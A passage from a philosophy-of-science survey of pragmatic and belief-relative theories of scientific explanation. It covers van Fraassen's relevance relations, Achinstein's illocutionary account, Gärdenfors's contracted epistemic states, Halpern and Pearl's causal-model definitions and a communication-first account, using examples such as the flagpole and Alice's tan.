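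If A and K(Q) together imply that the topic is true and its rivals are false, A gets the highest marks. Hempel's deductive explanations are of this kind. Otherwise, A should shift the probabilities in the topic's favour, though it need not make the topic more probable. In van Fraassen's example there are a thousand alternatives. At first, ten of them, including the topic, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090, but it leaves each of the other 999 with about 0.0009. It still favours the topic, which was at first only as probable as nine of its rivals and is now almost a hundred times as probable as any of them.

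This improves on Salmon's statistical-relevance model. In an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, someone sprays poison ivy with a defoliant that kills 90 per cent of the plants. The spray changed each plant's chance of survival, so it is statistically relevant to whether a plant survived. But it does not explain why a surviving plant is alive, and van Fraassen can account for this because the spray favoured the plant's death.

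Comparing answers can also show that one makes another irrelevant. A university admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men, although each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, because women tended to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. Suppose the university rejected Janet, who had applied to study history. Being a woman seems to have made her rejection more likely, but once we know her department, her sex makes no difference to the probability. Her choice of department is therefore a better answer to the question of why she was rejected.

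None of these tests solves the flagpole problem. The length of the shadow, the sun's elevation and the laws of optics together imply the height of the pole, so the shadow's length scores highest on favouring. Van Fraassen recognised that contrast classes do not help either. On his theory, only the relevance relation can exclude the shadow.

### The tower and the shadow

If the asymmetry comes from a relevance relation that context determines, a change of context should sometimes reverse it. Van Fraassen called this a "crucial test" of his account and wrote a short story to show that the account passes.

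The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower approaches. He asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier says he built it in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 years old that year, so he made the tower 175 feet high. The height determines the length of the shadow, given the sun's course and the laws of optics. That night a maid tells the narrator a different story. The Chevalier had killed a maid he loved to the point of madness, and the tower marks the place. He vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, and "that is why the tower had to be so high".

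In the Chevalier's account, the height of the tower explains the length of the shadow, while in the maid's, the shadow's length is supposed to explain the tower's height. The laws of optics are the same in both. Van Fraassen concluded that the facts alone don't determine which explains the other. We usually ask how something physically came about, and a tower's shadow doesn't explain that about the tower, but it can be the right answer when we ask about someone's purposes.

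The story does not prove this. In the maid's account, the Chevalier's wish that the shadow should reach the terrace explains the tower's height, and he had that wish before the tower existed. If a row of trees had grown up in the meantime and kept the shadow off the terrace, the tower would have been just as high, for the same reason. Van Fraassen says that the context shifts from one kind of efficient cause to another, "the second being a person's desires". In both accounts the cause comes before its effect and explains it.

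In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1997, first published in 1987), Kitcher and Salmon denied that the story solves the traditional problem. Kitcher later explained why. A full answer to the question about the tower's height would describe the builder's plan, how it was carried out and why the structure lasted. Someone who knows that the builder cared about shadows can learn something about that plan from the shadow's length. But the original puzzle concerned a derivation of the height from the shadow, the sun's elevation and the laws of light alone, and the story gives no context in which that derivation explains the height. Cani defends van Fraassen but concedes that he reinterpreted the problem and solved only the new version. Cani also observes that both accounts in the story rely on causes, which is a good reason to think that the asymmetry survived the change of context.

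### How any truth can explain any other

Kitcher and Salmon mainly objected that van Fraassen sets no limits on what can be a relevance relation. Kitcher illustrates the problem with a construction that works for any two true statements. Let A be "Oslo is in Norway" and B be "The driver died".

1. Let the topic be B, and let the contrast class contain only B and its denial. Since B is true, its only rival is false.
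2. Let R be the relation that A bears to this topic and contrast class, and that nothing else bears to anything. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so there is such a relation.
3. Choose a context in which people accept that the driver died, and in which nothing they accept implies that Oslo is not in Norway. The question then arises.
4. The only direct answer is "The driver died because Oslo is in Norway", and on van Fraassen's definition it is true.

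Ranking the answers need not help, because this answer has no competitors. It can even get the highest marks for favouring, because van Fraassen's theory allows context to select a K(Q) that includes the true statement "Either Oslo is not in Norway or the driver died". That statement alone does not imply that the driver died, but together with A it does.

Nobody would ask such a question, so Kitcher and Salmon also gave an example that somebody might take seriously, recounted in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993). The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other dates in that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. The answer describes the positions of the stars and planets. This description may be accurate, so we cannot dismiss the answer as false, and an astrological theory may imply that someone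 born under those stars would die on that day. Kitcher and Salmon thought we should reject the question because astral influence is not a relevance relation by the standards of twentieth-century science.

They concluded that van Fraassen faces a dilemma. If he sets no limits, anything can explain anything. If he sets limits that exclude such cases, he has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observable phenomena, which he wanted to deny. They praised his work as a theory of the *pragmatics* of explanation, meaning how context determines what people are asking, but denied that it is a theory of what explanation is.

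### Does accepted science set the limit?

Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen had already set a limit. Following the philosopher Alan Richardson, they cite van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors could matter, and people's interests then select among them. Since our science does not include astral influence, we should reject the question about Kennedy without ranking any answers. Cani agrees, and says the same limit rules out Kitcher's artificial relation.

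*The Scientific Image* does not apply this limit consistently. When van Fraassen introduces relevance relations, he asks why a metal conductor in a power station became warped. He says that if we are asking for the events leading up to this, "even spells cast by witches" would count as relevant, since we evaluate answers later. Kitcher and Salmon therefore had some reason to think that science plays a role only when we evaluate answers. But van Fraassen could adopt the stricter rule without changing much else, so it matters more whether the rule would work.

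It does exclude astrology. Lloyd and Anderson illustrate how it works with a study of smokers in which only one subject develops lung cancer. Bill asks for an explanation in terms of the subjects' smoking histories. Jane, who accepts a medical theory on which smoking matters, answers that this subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick believes that smoking is irrelevant. If he believes this because a tarot reader told him so, he has no right to reject the question and can say only that he doesn't know the answer. If he has good reasons to hold a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, he may reject the question.

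Suppose a whole community reasonably accepts Dick's theory. Its members may reject Bill's question, although smoking gave the subject cancer. A realist will say that their rejection is reasonable but that smoking still explains the cancer. Lloyd and Anderson answer that we can find out what is objectively relevant only by consulting the best available science. Salmon had hoped that Railton's ideal text, which contains everything relevant to an event, would provide the missing objectivity. Lloyd and Anderson reply that we have no access to this text except through current theories, so adding it would not change how scientists accept questions or give and judge answers.

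This is a good argument about what people are justified in saying, but it doesn't show that explanation itself depends on what they accept. If the community later discovers its mistake, its members will say that smoking explained the cancer all along, not that it began to do so when they changed their theory. Lloyd and Anderson can point out that the members are relying on their new theory, but the members' claim is that smoking was relevant even when no accepted theory listed it.

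Van Fraassen's wording fits both views. He says that context selects from factors "which are (or which the scientific theory lists as) objectively relevant". If he means factors that *are* relevant, the world limits what can explain what. If he means factors that the accepted theory *lists*, explanation is relative to the theory, and a community that accepted astrology could explain Kennedy's death by the stars. Cani accepts this consequence and says it presents no difficulty.

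The flagpole is a harder test than astrology, because the accepted theory connects the height and the shadow in both directions. To exclude the shadow as an explanation of the height, van Fraassen has to use a relation such as *being what produced* the topic, and in discussing Aristotle he says that a questioner may be interested in how something was produced. But that interest only selects the relation, and doesn't determine that the pole produces the shadow rather than the reverse. If this is a fact about the world, a realist has everything needed to solve the flagpole problem, and context only determines whether anybody is asking about production.

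Van Fraassen doubts that there are context-independent facts about causes. Claims about causes seem to depend on claims about what would have happened otherwise, and he argues that the truth of these varies with the speaker. Suppose a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder. Someone with the fuse in mind says, "If Tom lit that fuse, there would be an explosion." Someone who knows how careful Tom is says there would be no explosion, because Tom would have disconnected the fuse first. Van Fraassen thinks both may be right, because each holds something different fixed. He infers that science implies no such conditionals, apart from special cases whose truth is the same in every context.

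The example shows that the sentence about Tom is incomplete, but not that the facts behind it depend on the speaker. If we add that the fuse Tom lights is still connected to dry gunpowder, both speakers will expect an explosion. Similarly, we can say that someone shortens the pole while the sun stays where it is, and ask what happens to the shadow. There may be causal claims that we can't complete in this way, but the one about the flagpole seems to be one we can.

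A limit on relevance relations therefore need not bring back realism about atoms and other unobservable things, but it may well bring back realism about explanation. Cani rightly agrees that the two issues are separate, and notes that taking an answer about atoms literally is different from taking it to be independent of context. But the flagpole example suggests that context only selects the question, and that whether A answers it depends on what produced what.

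Kitcher and Salmon suggest that the genuine relevance relations may vary with the branch of science and its stage of development. Kitcher argues that finding these relations is the central task of a theory of explanation, and leaves open whether a single set holds for all sciences at all times.

Sintonen, in *Explanation*, points out a difficulty for any theory on which the questioner fixes the relevance relation. Someone who asks who authorised an arms deal knows that the answer must name a person. But when ancient astronomers asked why the equinoxes slowly shift, they did not know what type of answer to look for. Context could not have supplied a detailed relevance relation, because nobody had one in mind. They wanted to know what was responsible, whatever it was. Such questions suit a realist, because the type of answer depends on the world rather than on the inquirer.

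### Achinstein on the act of explaining

Peter Achinstein started with what a person does in explaining something. Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), treats an explanation as the product of an act, and holds that we cannot understand or evaluate the product without reference to the act. On his definition, a speaker explains why the driver died by uttering certain words if three conditions hold:

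- The speaker intends the words to make it understandable why the driver died.
- The speaker believes that the words express a correct answer to the question of why the driver died.
- The speaker intends to bring about this understanding by getting the audience to know that the answer is correct.

The last condition excludes indirect methods. A teacher might give the correct answer in Latin, hoping her puzzled pupils will look it up. She wants them to understand, and her answer is correct, but she hasn't explained anything to them.

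Speakers can satisfy Achinstein's definition even if they fail to make anyone understand, or if their answer is wrong. A chemist who sincerely attributed burning to phlogiston did explain burning, though incorrectly, which fits the usage that Bechtel relied on. The speaker's intention also distinguishes explaining from other acts performed with the same words, so "The driver was negligent" may be an explanation or an accusation. Achinstein therefore held that an explanation is a proposition paired with a type of act, explaining the matter in question, rather than just a proposition or an argument. He called his theory "illocutionary", a term for acts that people perform in speaking, such as promising and warning.

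Achinstein used the notion of *instructions* to account for the different ways people can understand the same event. These are rules about what an answer should be like, for example that it should name a physical cause or be quantitative. The physician and the town planner in Hanson's example follow different instructions. Instructions resemble van Fraassen's relevance relations, but they can also concern matters such as precision and level of detail.

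According to Achinstein, an explanation is good for an audience if it can make the matter understandable to them in a way that satisfies appropriate instructions. Roughly, instructions are appropriate if the audience does not yet understand the matter in the way they call for, a correct answer that follows them would provide that understanding, and the audience would find that understanding interesting and valuable. Instructions are also appropriate if the speaker reasonably believes that they meet these conditions.

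Achinstein's main example is Ernest Rutherford's 1911 explanation of why thin metal foil deflects some alpha particles through large angles. Rutherford proposed that an atom's positive charge is concentrated in a tiny nucleus. Cani reports that Achinstein held that this explanation succeeded partly because physicists already believed they should look for such explanations in the microscopic structure of matter. Rutherford's paper would be a poor explanation for a child who knows no algebra, though the atom is the same for the child and the physicists. Achinstein therefore called sentences of the form "E is a good explanation" pragmatic in a strong sense.

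Achinstein denied that van Fraassen's theory is genuinely pragmatic. His claim is plausible for direct answers, because once context has fixed the topic, contrast class and relevance relation, whether a statement is a direct answer does not depend on who is speaking or listening. It is less plausible for the ranking of answers, which depends on what the people in the conversation accept.

The main objection to Achinstein is that he describes what it is to explain something but not what makes an explanation correct. On his view, an explanation is correct if the proposition it contains is true, for example that the reason why the driver died is that the brakes failed. But this assumes that the brake failure is the reason, and philosophers wanted to know what makes it the reason. *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* argues that Achinstein did not undermine Hempel's distinction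 between pragmatic and non-pragmatic explanations. Hempel could accept everything Achinstein says about audiences as an account of pragmatic explanation.

Sintonen replaces Hempel's two-place relation with a five-place one, in which a speaker explains something to a hearer by uttering words in a problem context. He requires the answer to be of the right type, new to the hearer and to the point, and to change what the hearer knows or believes in the intended way. But he also requires that the explanandum be true *because* the answer is. This last requirement contains the relation that Hempel and Oppenheim were trying to define, while the others concern communication.

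Achinstein argued that earlier attempts to define correct explanation failed because we cannot tell whether an argument explains an event just by examining its form and checking that its premises are true. Suppose that Jones eats a pound of arsenic, and that everyone who does so dies within a day. It follows that Jones dies within a day, and he does, but in a traffic accident unrelated to the poison. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, yet the arsenic does not explain his death. To discover this, we have to investigate what happened to Jones. The example is a good reason to doubt that correctness is a matter of logic, but it does not support making correctness relative to an audience, because the arsenic did not kill Jones whatever instructions an audience would like the explainer to follow.

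## Explanation relative to what a person already believes, 1980 to 2025

To measure how far an answer favours its topic, van Fraassen had to set aside the knowledge that the topic is true, and he let context determine how. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a definite procedure. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (1980), he argued that to tell whether one statement explains another, we have to consider what the person who wants the explanation believes, as well as the two statements themselves.

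Gärdenfors's basic idea is that an explanation makes the explanandum less surprising. But people who ask why something is so are usually already certain that it is, and nothing can raise a probability of 1. He therefore considers the person's *contracted* epistemic state, which is as close as possible to their actual one except that they no longer accept the explanandum. If they learned the explanandum by observation, we can usually take the contracted state to be the one they were in beforehand.

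Páez (2009), in *Artificial explanations*, sets out the conditions from Gärdenfors's later book *Knowledge in Flux* (1988). Let P stand for the person's probabilities now and P⁻ for their probabilities in the contracted state. A explains B, relative to that person, only if:

- P⁻(B | A) > P⁻(B), so A would have made B more likely.
- P(A) < 1, so the person is not already certain of A.

In a case adapted from Gärdenfors, Alice comes back from a trip and her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome," she says. Suppose she is tanned if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if something else tanned her, such as a tanning salon. Before Bob saw her, he gave a probability of 0.1 to her being in Rome, 0.8 to sunny weather there and 0.05 to another cause, and he took the three to be independent. The probability that neither Rome nor another cause tanned her was (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)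 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.874, so P⁻(tan) is about 0.13. If she was in Rome, that probability is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so P⁻(tan | Rome) is 0.81 and her answer passes the test.

The result changes with what Bob knows. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, the probability of a tan is 0.05 whether or not she was there, and her answer explains nothing. It also explains nothing if he already knew that she was there, since the probability was 0.81 before she spoke. "It was sunny" would help him then, because it raises the probability from 0.81 to 1. If he had known nothing about the trip, the same words would have raised it only from 0.126 to 0.145.

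A realist can agree with part of this. If it really rained all week, Alice did not get her tan in Rome, so her trip does not explain it on any view. But if it was sunny and Bob already knew about the trip, a realist will say that the trip explains the tan, even though Alice has told him nothing new. A realist will also disagree with Gärdenfors if Bob wrongly believes it rained, because the trip then explains the tan on a realist account, although it does not change Bob's expectations.

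### Expecting something without understanding it

Faye (2007), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, objects that explanations do not raise the probability of what they explain. If he finds his dahlias wilted, he is already certain that they have wilted, and hearing about the night's frost does not make him more certain. This objection does not apply to Gärdenfors's account, because Gärdenfors compares probabilities in the contracted state, in which Faye has not yet seen the flowers.

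However, contraction does not always help. Páez describes an old sailor who, like the sailors in Salmon's discussion of the tides, can predict the tide without understanding it. Even if he had not seen the tide rise at noon, he would have been almost certain that it would, so learning Newton's explanation would hardly change the probability he assigns to it. Raising the probability of the explanandum therefore does not seem necessary for explaining it.

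Reducing surprise is not sufficient for explanation either. Páez imagines a tourist in the Sahara who believes that it never rains there and is surprised by an approaching storm. If somebody had told her that the barometer was falling, and that a storm follows whenever it falls, she would have expected the storm but still wouldn't know why it was coming. Likewise, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) note in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* that someone who is unsure whether men can become pregnant would be less surprised that a man is not pregnant on hearing that he takes birth-control pills.

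Páez concludes that Gärdenfors gave an account of justification (what supports a belief), not of explanation. The barometer case supports this conclusion. Contraction solves a technical problem that Hempel and van Fraassen both faced, but it does not separate the reasons why the storm occurred from facts that would only have led us to expect it.

Páez also doubts that there is always a prior probability to raise. He has no idea whether it rained in the Azores today, or whether Bolivia's economy grew by more than 1 per cent in 1987, and he thinks it rational to suspend judgement instead of assigning a probability. This objection is less damaging, because it applies to any use of exact probabilities to model beliefs, and Gärdenfors's comparison might still work in a looser form.

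Páez also complains that an explanation loses all its power once somebody knows it. Gärdenfors treated paresis much as van Fraassen did, and held that nothing explains why Nietzsche developed it and other syphilitics did not. Páez replies that someone who asks this already knows the explanation: every syphilitic has a small chance of paresis. But that chance is the same for syphilitics who never developed it, so Alice's case is better evidence for the complaint. Alice knows she was in Rome, so relative to her beliefs the trip does not explain her tan, yet she can truthfully say that she is tanned because she was there.

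### Models of causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept Gärdenfors's idea that explanation is relative to an epistemic state, but replaced the raising of probabilities with causation. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2008, first published in 2005) defines explanation using a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables and equations. *Exogenous* variables represent background conditions that the model takes as given. Each *endogenous* variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. A *context* is a setting of the exogenous variables, and it determines the values of all the other variables. In Alice's case, the equation for the tan sets it to 1 if Rome and sun are both 1 or if the other cause is 1, and to 0 otherwise.

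Each equation represents a separate mechanism, so we can ask what would happen if something from outside overrode one of them and left the rest in force. Such a change is an *intervention*. A model of a flagpole would contain an equation that gives the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's elevation. Intervening to make the pole taller lengthens the shadow, but intervening on the shadow, perhaps by shining a lamp on part of it, overrides the shadow's equation and leaves the pole's height unchanged.

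Halpern and Pearl can therefore say that the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. Whoever builds the model sets this direction by writing an equation for the shadow in terms of the height, and Halpern and Pearl do not derive the direction from anything more basic. A model with the opposite equation would be wrong about how the world works.

We can use the equations to work out what would happen under any intervention, but Bob wants to know what tanned Alice on this occasion. Halpern and Pearl call this an *actual cause*. A simple test of whether A caused B is whether B would not have happened *but for* A. The test breaks down if two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest and either match would have been enough to burn it down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so neither match passes the test. Halpern and Pearl therefore let us change other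 variables too. If we suppose that one arsonist dropped no match, whether the forest burns depends on the other.

In outline, A is an actual cause of B in a context if:

- A and B are both true.
- For some setting of certain other variables, B would be false if A were changed. While A keeps its actual value, moving any of those variables to that setting leaves B true.
- A has no superfluous parts.

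Halpern and Pearl call A a *sufficient cause* if it meets these requirements, except perhaps the last. The term is misleading, because it applies to each match alone even when the forest would burn only if both fell. They also accept "the first arsonist dropped a match and sneezed" as a sufficient cause of the fire. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, prefer the name "weak actual cause" and note that Halpern no longer regards this as an adequate definition of sufficiency.

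The causes and effects in these models are propositions, which makes them finer-grained than Davidson's events. Suppose heavy rain in April prevents a forest from catching fire in May, and lightning then sets it alight in June. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, the rain is a cause of there being a fire in June but not of there being a fire. For Davidson, the fire and the June fire are one event, with the same causes however we describe it. So Halpern and Pearl can distinguish explaining from causing by what the person asking already knows, without relying on sensitivity to description.

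### Four conditions and a suntan

A cause, for Halpern and Pearl, is something we look for when we have all the relevant facts. An explanation supplies facts that somebody lacks. Let K be the set of contexts that the person considers possible. In the simplest version, where the person already knows the equations, A explains B relative to K if four conditions hold:

- *Certainty* (EX1): B is true in every context in K.
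- *Causation* (EX2): A is a sufficient cause of B in every context in K in which A is true.
- *Minimality* (EX3): No part of A satisfies the causation condition by itself.
- *Novelty* (EX4): A is false in at least one context in K and true in at least one other.

Once Bob has seen the tan, five situations remain possible for him. The probabilities below follow from the earlier figures.

| Alice in Rome | Sunny in Rome | Other cause | Bob's probability | Is her being in Rome a cause of the tan? |
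|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0.07 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.29 | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.60 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.03 | Yes |

"I was in Rome" fails the causation condition because in one situation Alice was in Rome, but Rome was rainy and something else caused her tan. The condition allows no exceptions, even though this situation has a probability of only 0.01.

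"I was in Rome and it was sunny" meets the conditions. It is a sufficient cause of the tan in both situations in which it is true, and Bob does not know beforehand whether it is true. It is also minimal. Rome alone fails for the reason just given, and sun alone fails because it may have been sunny in Rome while Alice was at home and visited a salon. Halpern and Pearl reach the same verdict about Victoria, who may have tanned in the Canary Islands, and call the holiday and the sunshine together the only complete explanation of her tan. Yet visiting the tanning salon is also a complete explanation under their four conditions, because it is a cause of the tan in every situation in which she went there. The conditions do not require that A be true in the actual world, although Halpern and Pearl say one could easily add this. Without it, they define what *could* explain the tan for all Bob knows,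 which is similar to Hempel's notion of a potential explanation.

Their definition allows "I was in Rome" to be a *partial* explanation. Its goodness is the probability, given that Alice was in Rome, that her being there was a sufficient cause of the tan. On the figures above, this is 0.080/0.081, or about 0.99. That is a sensible measure of how safely Bob can rely on her answer. But people would simply say she has explained her tan, and the definition counts her answer as only partial because of a remote possibility that did not occur.

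The causation condition excludes the barometer. Forcing a falling barometer to rise would not stop the rain, so its fall is not a cause of rain in any context, however strongly it suggests rain. The minimality condition excludes another case, in which somebody explains Alice's tan to Bob by saying, "It is raining in Oslo, and Alice is tanned." This statement satisfies Gärdenfors's two conditions, because Bob is not certain of it, not knowing the weather in Oslo, and it raises the probability of Alice's tan to 1. Halpern and Pearl credit this objection to Chajewska and Halpern's *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (1997).

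The novelty condition makes explanation relative to the listener even when the causes are not in doubt. Gärdenfors's example is a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work with asbestos. A listener may know that he worked with asbestos but not that it causes cancer, or the reverse, and may need to hear whichever fact is missing. Because the missing fact can be a causal one, Halpern and Pearl also give a more general definition, which lets an explanation include information about the causal model itself. Relative to someone who already knows both facts, the illness has no explanation.

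Halpern and Pearl recognise that it sounds wrong to say a fact cannot explain something to a person who already knows the fact, since people say "Aha! That explains it" *after* discovering it. They reply that the fact explains relative to the person's state of knowledge before the discovery. This accounts for the exclamation, but not for a doctor who has known about a patient's asbestos exposure for years and still says that it explains the illness. Their definition is closer to that of an informative answer than to what people ordinarily mean by "explains".

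### Later versions

Halpern has since changed both definitions. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) revised the definition of actual cause for the second time since 2001. The new version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. If either match alone would have burned the forest, the pair is now the cause, and neither match is a cause by itself.

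Halpern (2025), *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, gives his revised definition of explanation. For A to explain B, bringing about A must ensure B in every situation the person considers possible, and wherever A and B are both true, some part of A must belong to a cause of B. "Rome and sunny" still passes and "Rome" alone still fails. But the person no longer has to be certain of the explanandum, and a fact they already know can be an explanation, though a "trivial" one. This brings the definition closer to ordinary usage. McAreavey and Liu report that Borner found cases that the revised definition also gets wrong and proposed another definition.

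A further kind of relativity comes from the choice of variables. Halpern notes that a statement cannot be an explanation if the model's language cannot express it. He and Pearl gave the example of a television that has sound but no picture. The picture tube may be faulty, but sometimes the picture disappears for reasons nobody can identify. If the model leaves those reasons in the background, the blank screen may have no complete explanation. If it includes a variable for them, "the mysterious factor was at work" can become a complete explanation. They compare this to introducing gods to account for puzzling events, or naming a cluster of symptoms. A realist will say that naming a factor lets us state an explanation but does not create one, and that "the mysterious factor" explains very little until someone identifies it.

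Halpern applies the revised definition to mathematics, where its relativity is easy to see. One answer to why 4,373 is the sum of two squares is that 62² + 23² = 4,373. Another is that 4,373 is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and Fermat's theorem says that every such prime is the sum of two squares. Mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so a perfect reasoner would already know them all and learn nothing from either answer. Halpern therefore lets K include impossible situations, such as one in which 4,373 is not prime.

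He argues that for a typical person who knows Fermat's theorem, the fact about primes is an explanation and the sum is only a partial one. He adds that the sum may explain the result to someone with different beliefs. Many mathematicians would agree that the theorem gives the better explanation, but it is less clear that the reason is what anyone considers possible. The theorem connects the result with a property shared by infinitely many numbers, and that connection does not depend on who is asking.

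### Explaining as helping a listener

Harding and colleagues begin with the conversation. They accept Halpern and Pearl's certainty condition, on which Bob knows the fact he is asking about, and drop the other three. Causation enters instead through the meaning of "because". "B because A" is true in a situation if A is an actual cause of B there, and false otherwise. The rest of the account describes how people choose and interpret such sentences. It has three idealised participants:

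- The *literal listener* believes what he hears. He rules out every situation in which the sentence is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.
- The *speaker* knows the actual situation and wants to help. She chooses the answer that will lead the literal listener to act most successfully, after subtracting the cost of saying and understanding it.
- The *pragmatic listener* knows that the speaker chooses in this way, and he draws conclusions from what she did not say as well as from what she did.

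A speaker in situation s chooses answer m with probability P(m | s), which rises with the answer's usefulness minus the effort of giving it. The pragmatic listener then gives each situation a new probability proportional to Prior(s) × P(m | s). An explanation is *good* to the extent that hearing it improves the results the listener can expect from his choices.

Alice's answer is no longer a problem. "I'm tanned because I was in Rome" is true only in the two situations in which her being in Rome caused the tan, so if Bob believes her, he can infer that the week was sunny. He could not infer this from "I was in Rome" taken only as a report of where she was. Halpern and Pearl asked whether being in Rome would have caused the tan in every situation in which she was there, whereas Harding and colleagues let her assert that it did. The second approach seems a better account of how people use "because".

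They have a separate reason for dropping each of the other conditions:

- *Causation*: A house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought, and Bob does not know whether thatch, drought or both can cause fires. If only the thatch mattered, "because of the thatch" is a good answer. It fails Halpern and Pearl's condition because Bob also considers it possible that only the drought mattered.
- *Minimality*: If two flatmates each drank Bob's milk and he wants to confront whoever did it, Alice should name both, though naming one would be true and shorter.
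- *Novelty*: Bob arrives late for a meeting and finds Charlie cross. He knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether Charlie also minds that he forgot Charlie's birthday. Alice has time to mention one cause and says, "Because you were late." Bob infers that the birthday is not a cause, because otherwise she would have mentioned it. She has told him only of a cause he already knew, and has still helped him decide what to apologise for.

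The last case is a convincing counterexample to the rule that an explanation must cite something new, though it depends on Alice having no time to give a fuller answer.

### Deriving the virtues

Philosophers often list features that make explanations better, such as simplicity, and then argue about their relative weight. Harding and colleagues try to derive these features from usefulness. On their account, speakers tend to cite causes the listener doesn't know about, because known ones seldom change what the listener will do, and they prefer short answers because long ones take more effort.

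Similar reasoning determines the right level of detail. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. If Alice tells Bob that it pecked because the target is scarlet, she is right, but Bob would think that the pigeon pecks only at scarlet, since otherwise she would have said "red". "Because the target is red" is more useful to him if he wants to buy more targets.

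They also discuss a case like Davidson's newspaper example. If the short circuit that caused a fire was also the most noteworthy event of the year, then "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" is true but seems a poor explanation. They answer that the two descriptions of the event mean the same thing in the model, but the longer one takes more effort to interpret. The longer one may even be the better answer for someone who knows which event it was but has never heard the term "short circuit". This accounts for which answer to give but leaves open the realist's point that being noteworthy had nothing to do with starting the fire.

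The thatched house example shows how a listener's interests matter. Bob's roof is thatched. He thinks it equally likely that fires require thatch, drought, both together or either one. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him, whatever the causes. Keeping it is worth 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise. If fires actually require both thatch and drought, Alice can truthfully cite either, but citing the thatch makes Bob more likely to replace his roof.

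With these figures, a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof without asking anyone, because keeping it has an expected value of −0.5. Citing the thatch has an advantage only if he sometimes chooses badly, which the model allows. Making a safe thatched roof worth 4 to him would fix the example. He would then keep the roof by default and on hearing about the drought, but replace it on hearing about the thatch.

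### Rare causes and common causes

The account's most specific result concerns norms. Alice often does not know how Bob will use her answer. Harding and colleagues assume that she then tries to tell him what would help him control the outcome in similar cases. They model this as a *manipulation game*, in which Bob chooses one variable to change and his score is the probability that changing it would change the outcome.

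Suppose that thatch is rare, with a probability of 0.1, and drought is common, with a probability of 0.6. If a fire requires both, changing the thatch makes a difference only when there is a drought, so thatch scores 0.6. Changing the drought makes a difference only when there is thatch, so drought scores 0.1. Alice should cite the thatch, the rarer cause. If either is enough for a fire, changing the thatch makes a difference only when there is no drought, so thatch scores 0.4. Changing the drought makes a difference only when there is no thatch, so drought scores 0.9. In this case Alice should cite the drought, the more common cause.

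This reversal matches several experiments that Harding and colleagues cite, including those by Kominsky and colleagues (2015) and by Gerstenberg and Icard (2020). People tend to select abnormal causes when an outcome requires several together and normal causes when one is enough. The account also fits a study by Kirfel and colleagues (2022), in which people drew inferences from the cause a speaker cited. If they knew which cause was normal, they could infer whether the outcome required both, and if they knew how the causes combined, they could infer which was normal.

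Van Fraassen's ranking of answers does less well here. He preferred answers that are more probable given background knowledge, which favours the common cause even when the outcome requires both causes.

The account given by Harding and colleagues agrees with earlier experiments on the direction of the effects, but they do not test new numerical predictions. They point out that with two-valued variables the scores in their game coincide with a causal version of an older psychological measure of causal strength. A psychologist could therefore explain much of the same data by saying that people judge some causes to be stronger, without mentioning a listener. The inferences that listeners draw from a speaker's choice are better evidence for the conversational part of the account. The derivation covers only what is statistically normal, and it does not by itself explain why we single out Flora,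 who broke her habit of watering the orchids, when nobody else watered them either.

### What remains relative

The three accounts differ on what is relative to a person's beliefs. Suppose that Rome was sunny, that the trip tanned Alice, and that Bob already knew about the trip. For Gärdenfors, the trip does not explain the tan relative to Bob's beliefs. He later analysed causation between single events by contracting epistemic states too, so on his view neither explanation nor causation is independent of belief. Halpern and Pearl agree about the explanation in its original form, but for them the trip *caused* the tan whatever Bob knows, given a fixed model and context. For Harding and colleagues, "Alice is tanned because she was in Rome" is true, and Bob's beliefs and aims determine only how useful it is to him.

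On their reinterpretation of Hanson's road accident, the physician, the barrister and the others cite different parts of one causal model, and the best part to cite depends on what the audience has to decide. If the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's injuries would not help. This view also avoids Kitcher and Salmon's objection to van Fraassen, because no choice of context can make Oslo's location a cause of the driver's death.

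An account that puts communication first thus contains much of what a realist wants. Harding and colleagues present goodness as central, because judgements about good and bad explanations are the data that a theory must fit. But they need true causal claims before they can ask which are useful. They assume that an adequate definition of actual cause exists, and require only that it count both causes when each is enough on its own. Halpern's latest definition meets that requirement only if we also count the parts of a cause as causes. Bob's plans for his roof do not help to settle disagreements over such cases, because those disagreements are about how to define causation.

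The conversational model is also harder to apply when nobody is talking. A scientist can look for the explanation of a disease outbreak without intending to tell anyone. Harding and colleagues suggest that she is trying to become able to answer a listener who might ask why. That may be right, but she would become able to answer by finding the bacterium. Their model cannot yet represent that discovery, because it assumes that the listener already knows which variables there are and is uncertain only about their values and connections. They acknowledge this limit and leave it to future work.

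## Explanations as reports of fixed dependence, 1981 to 2021

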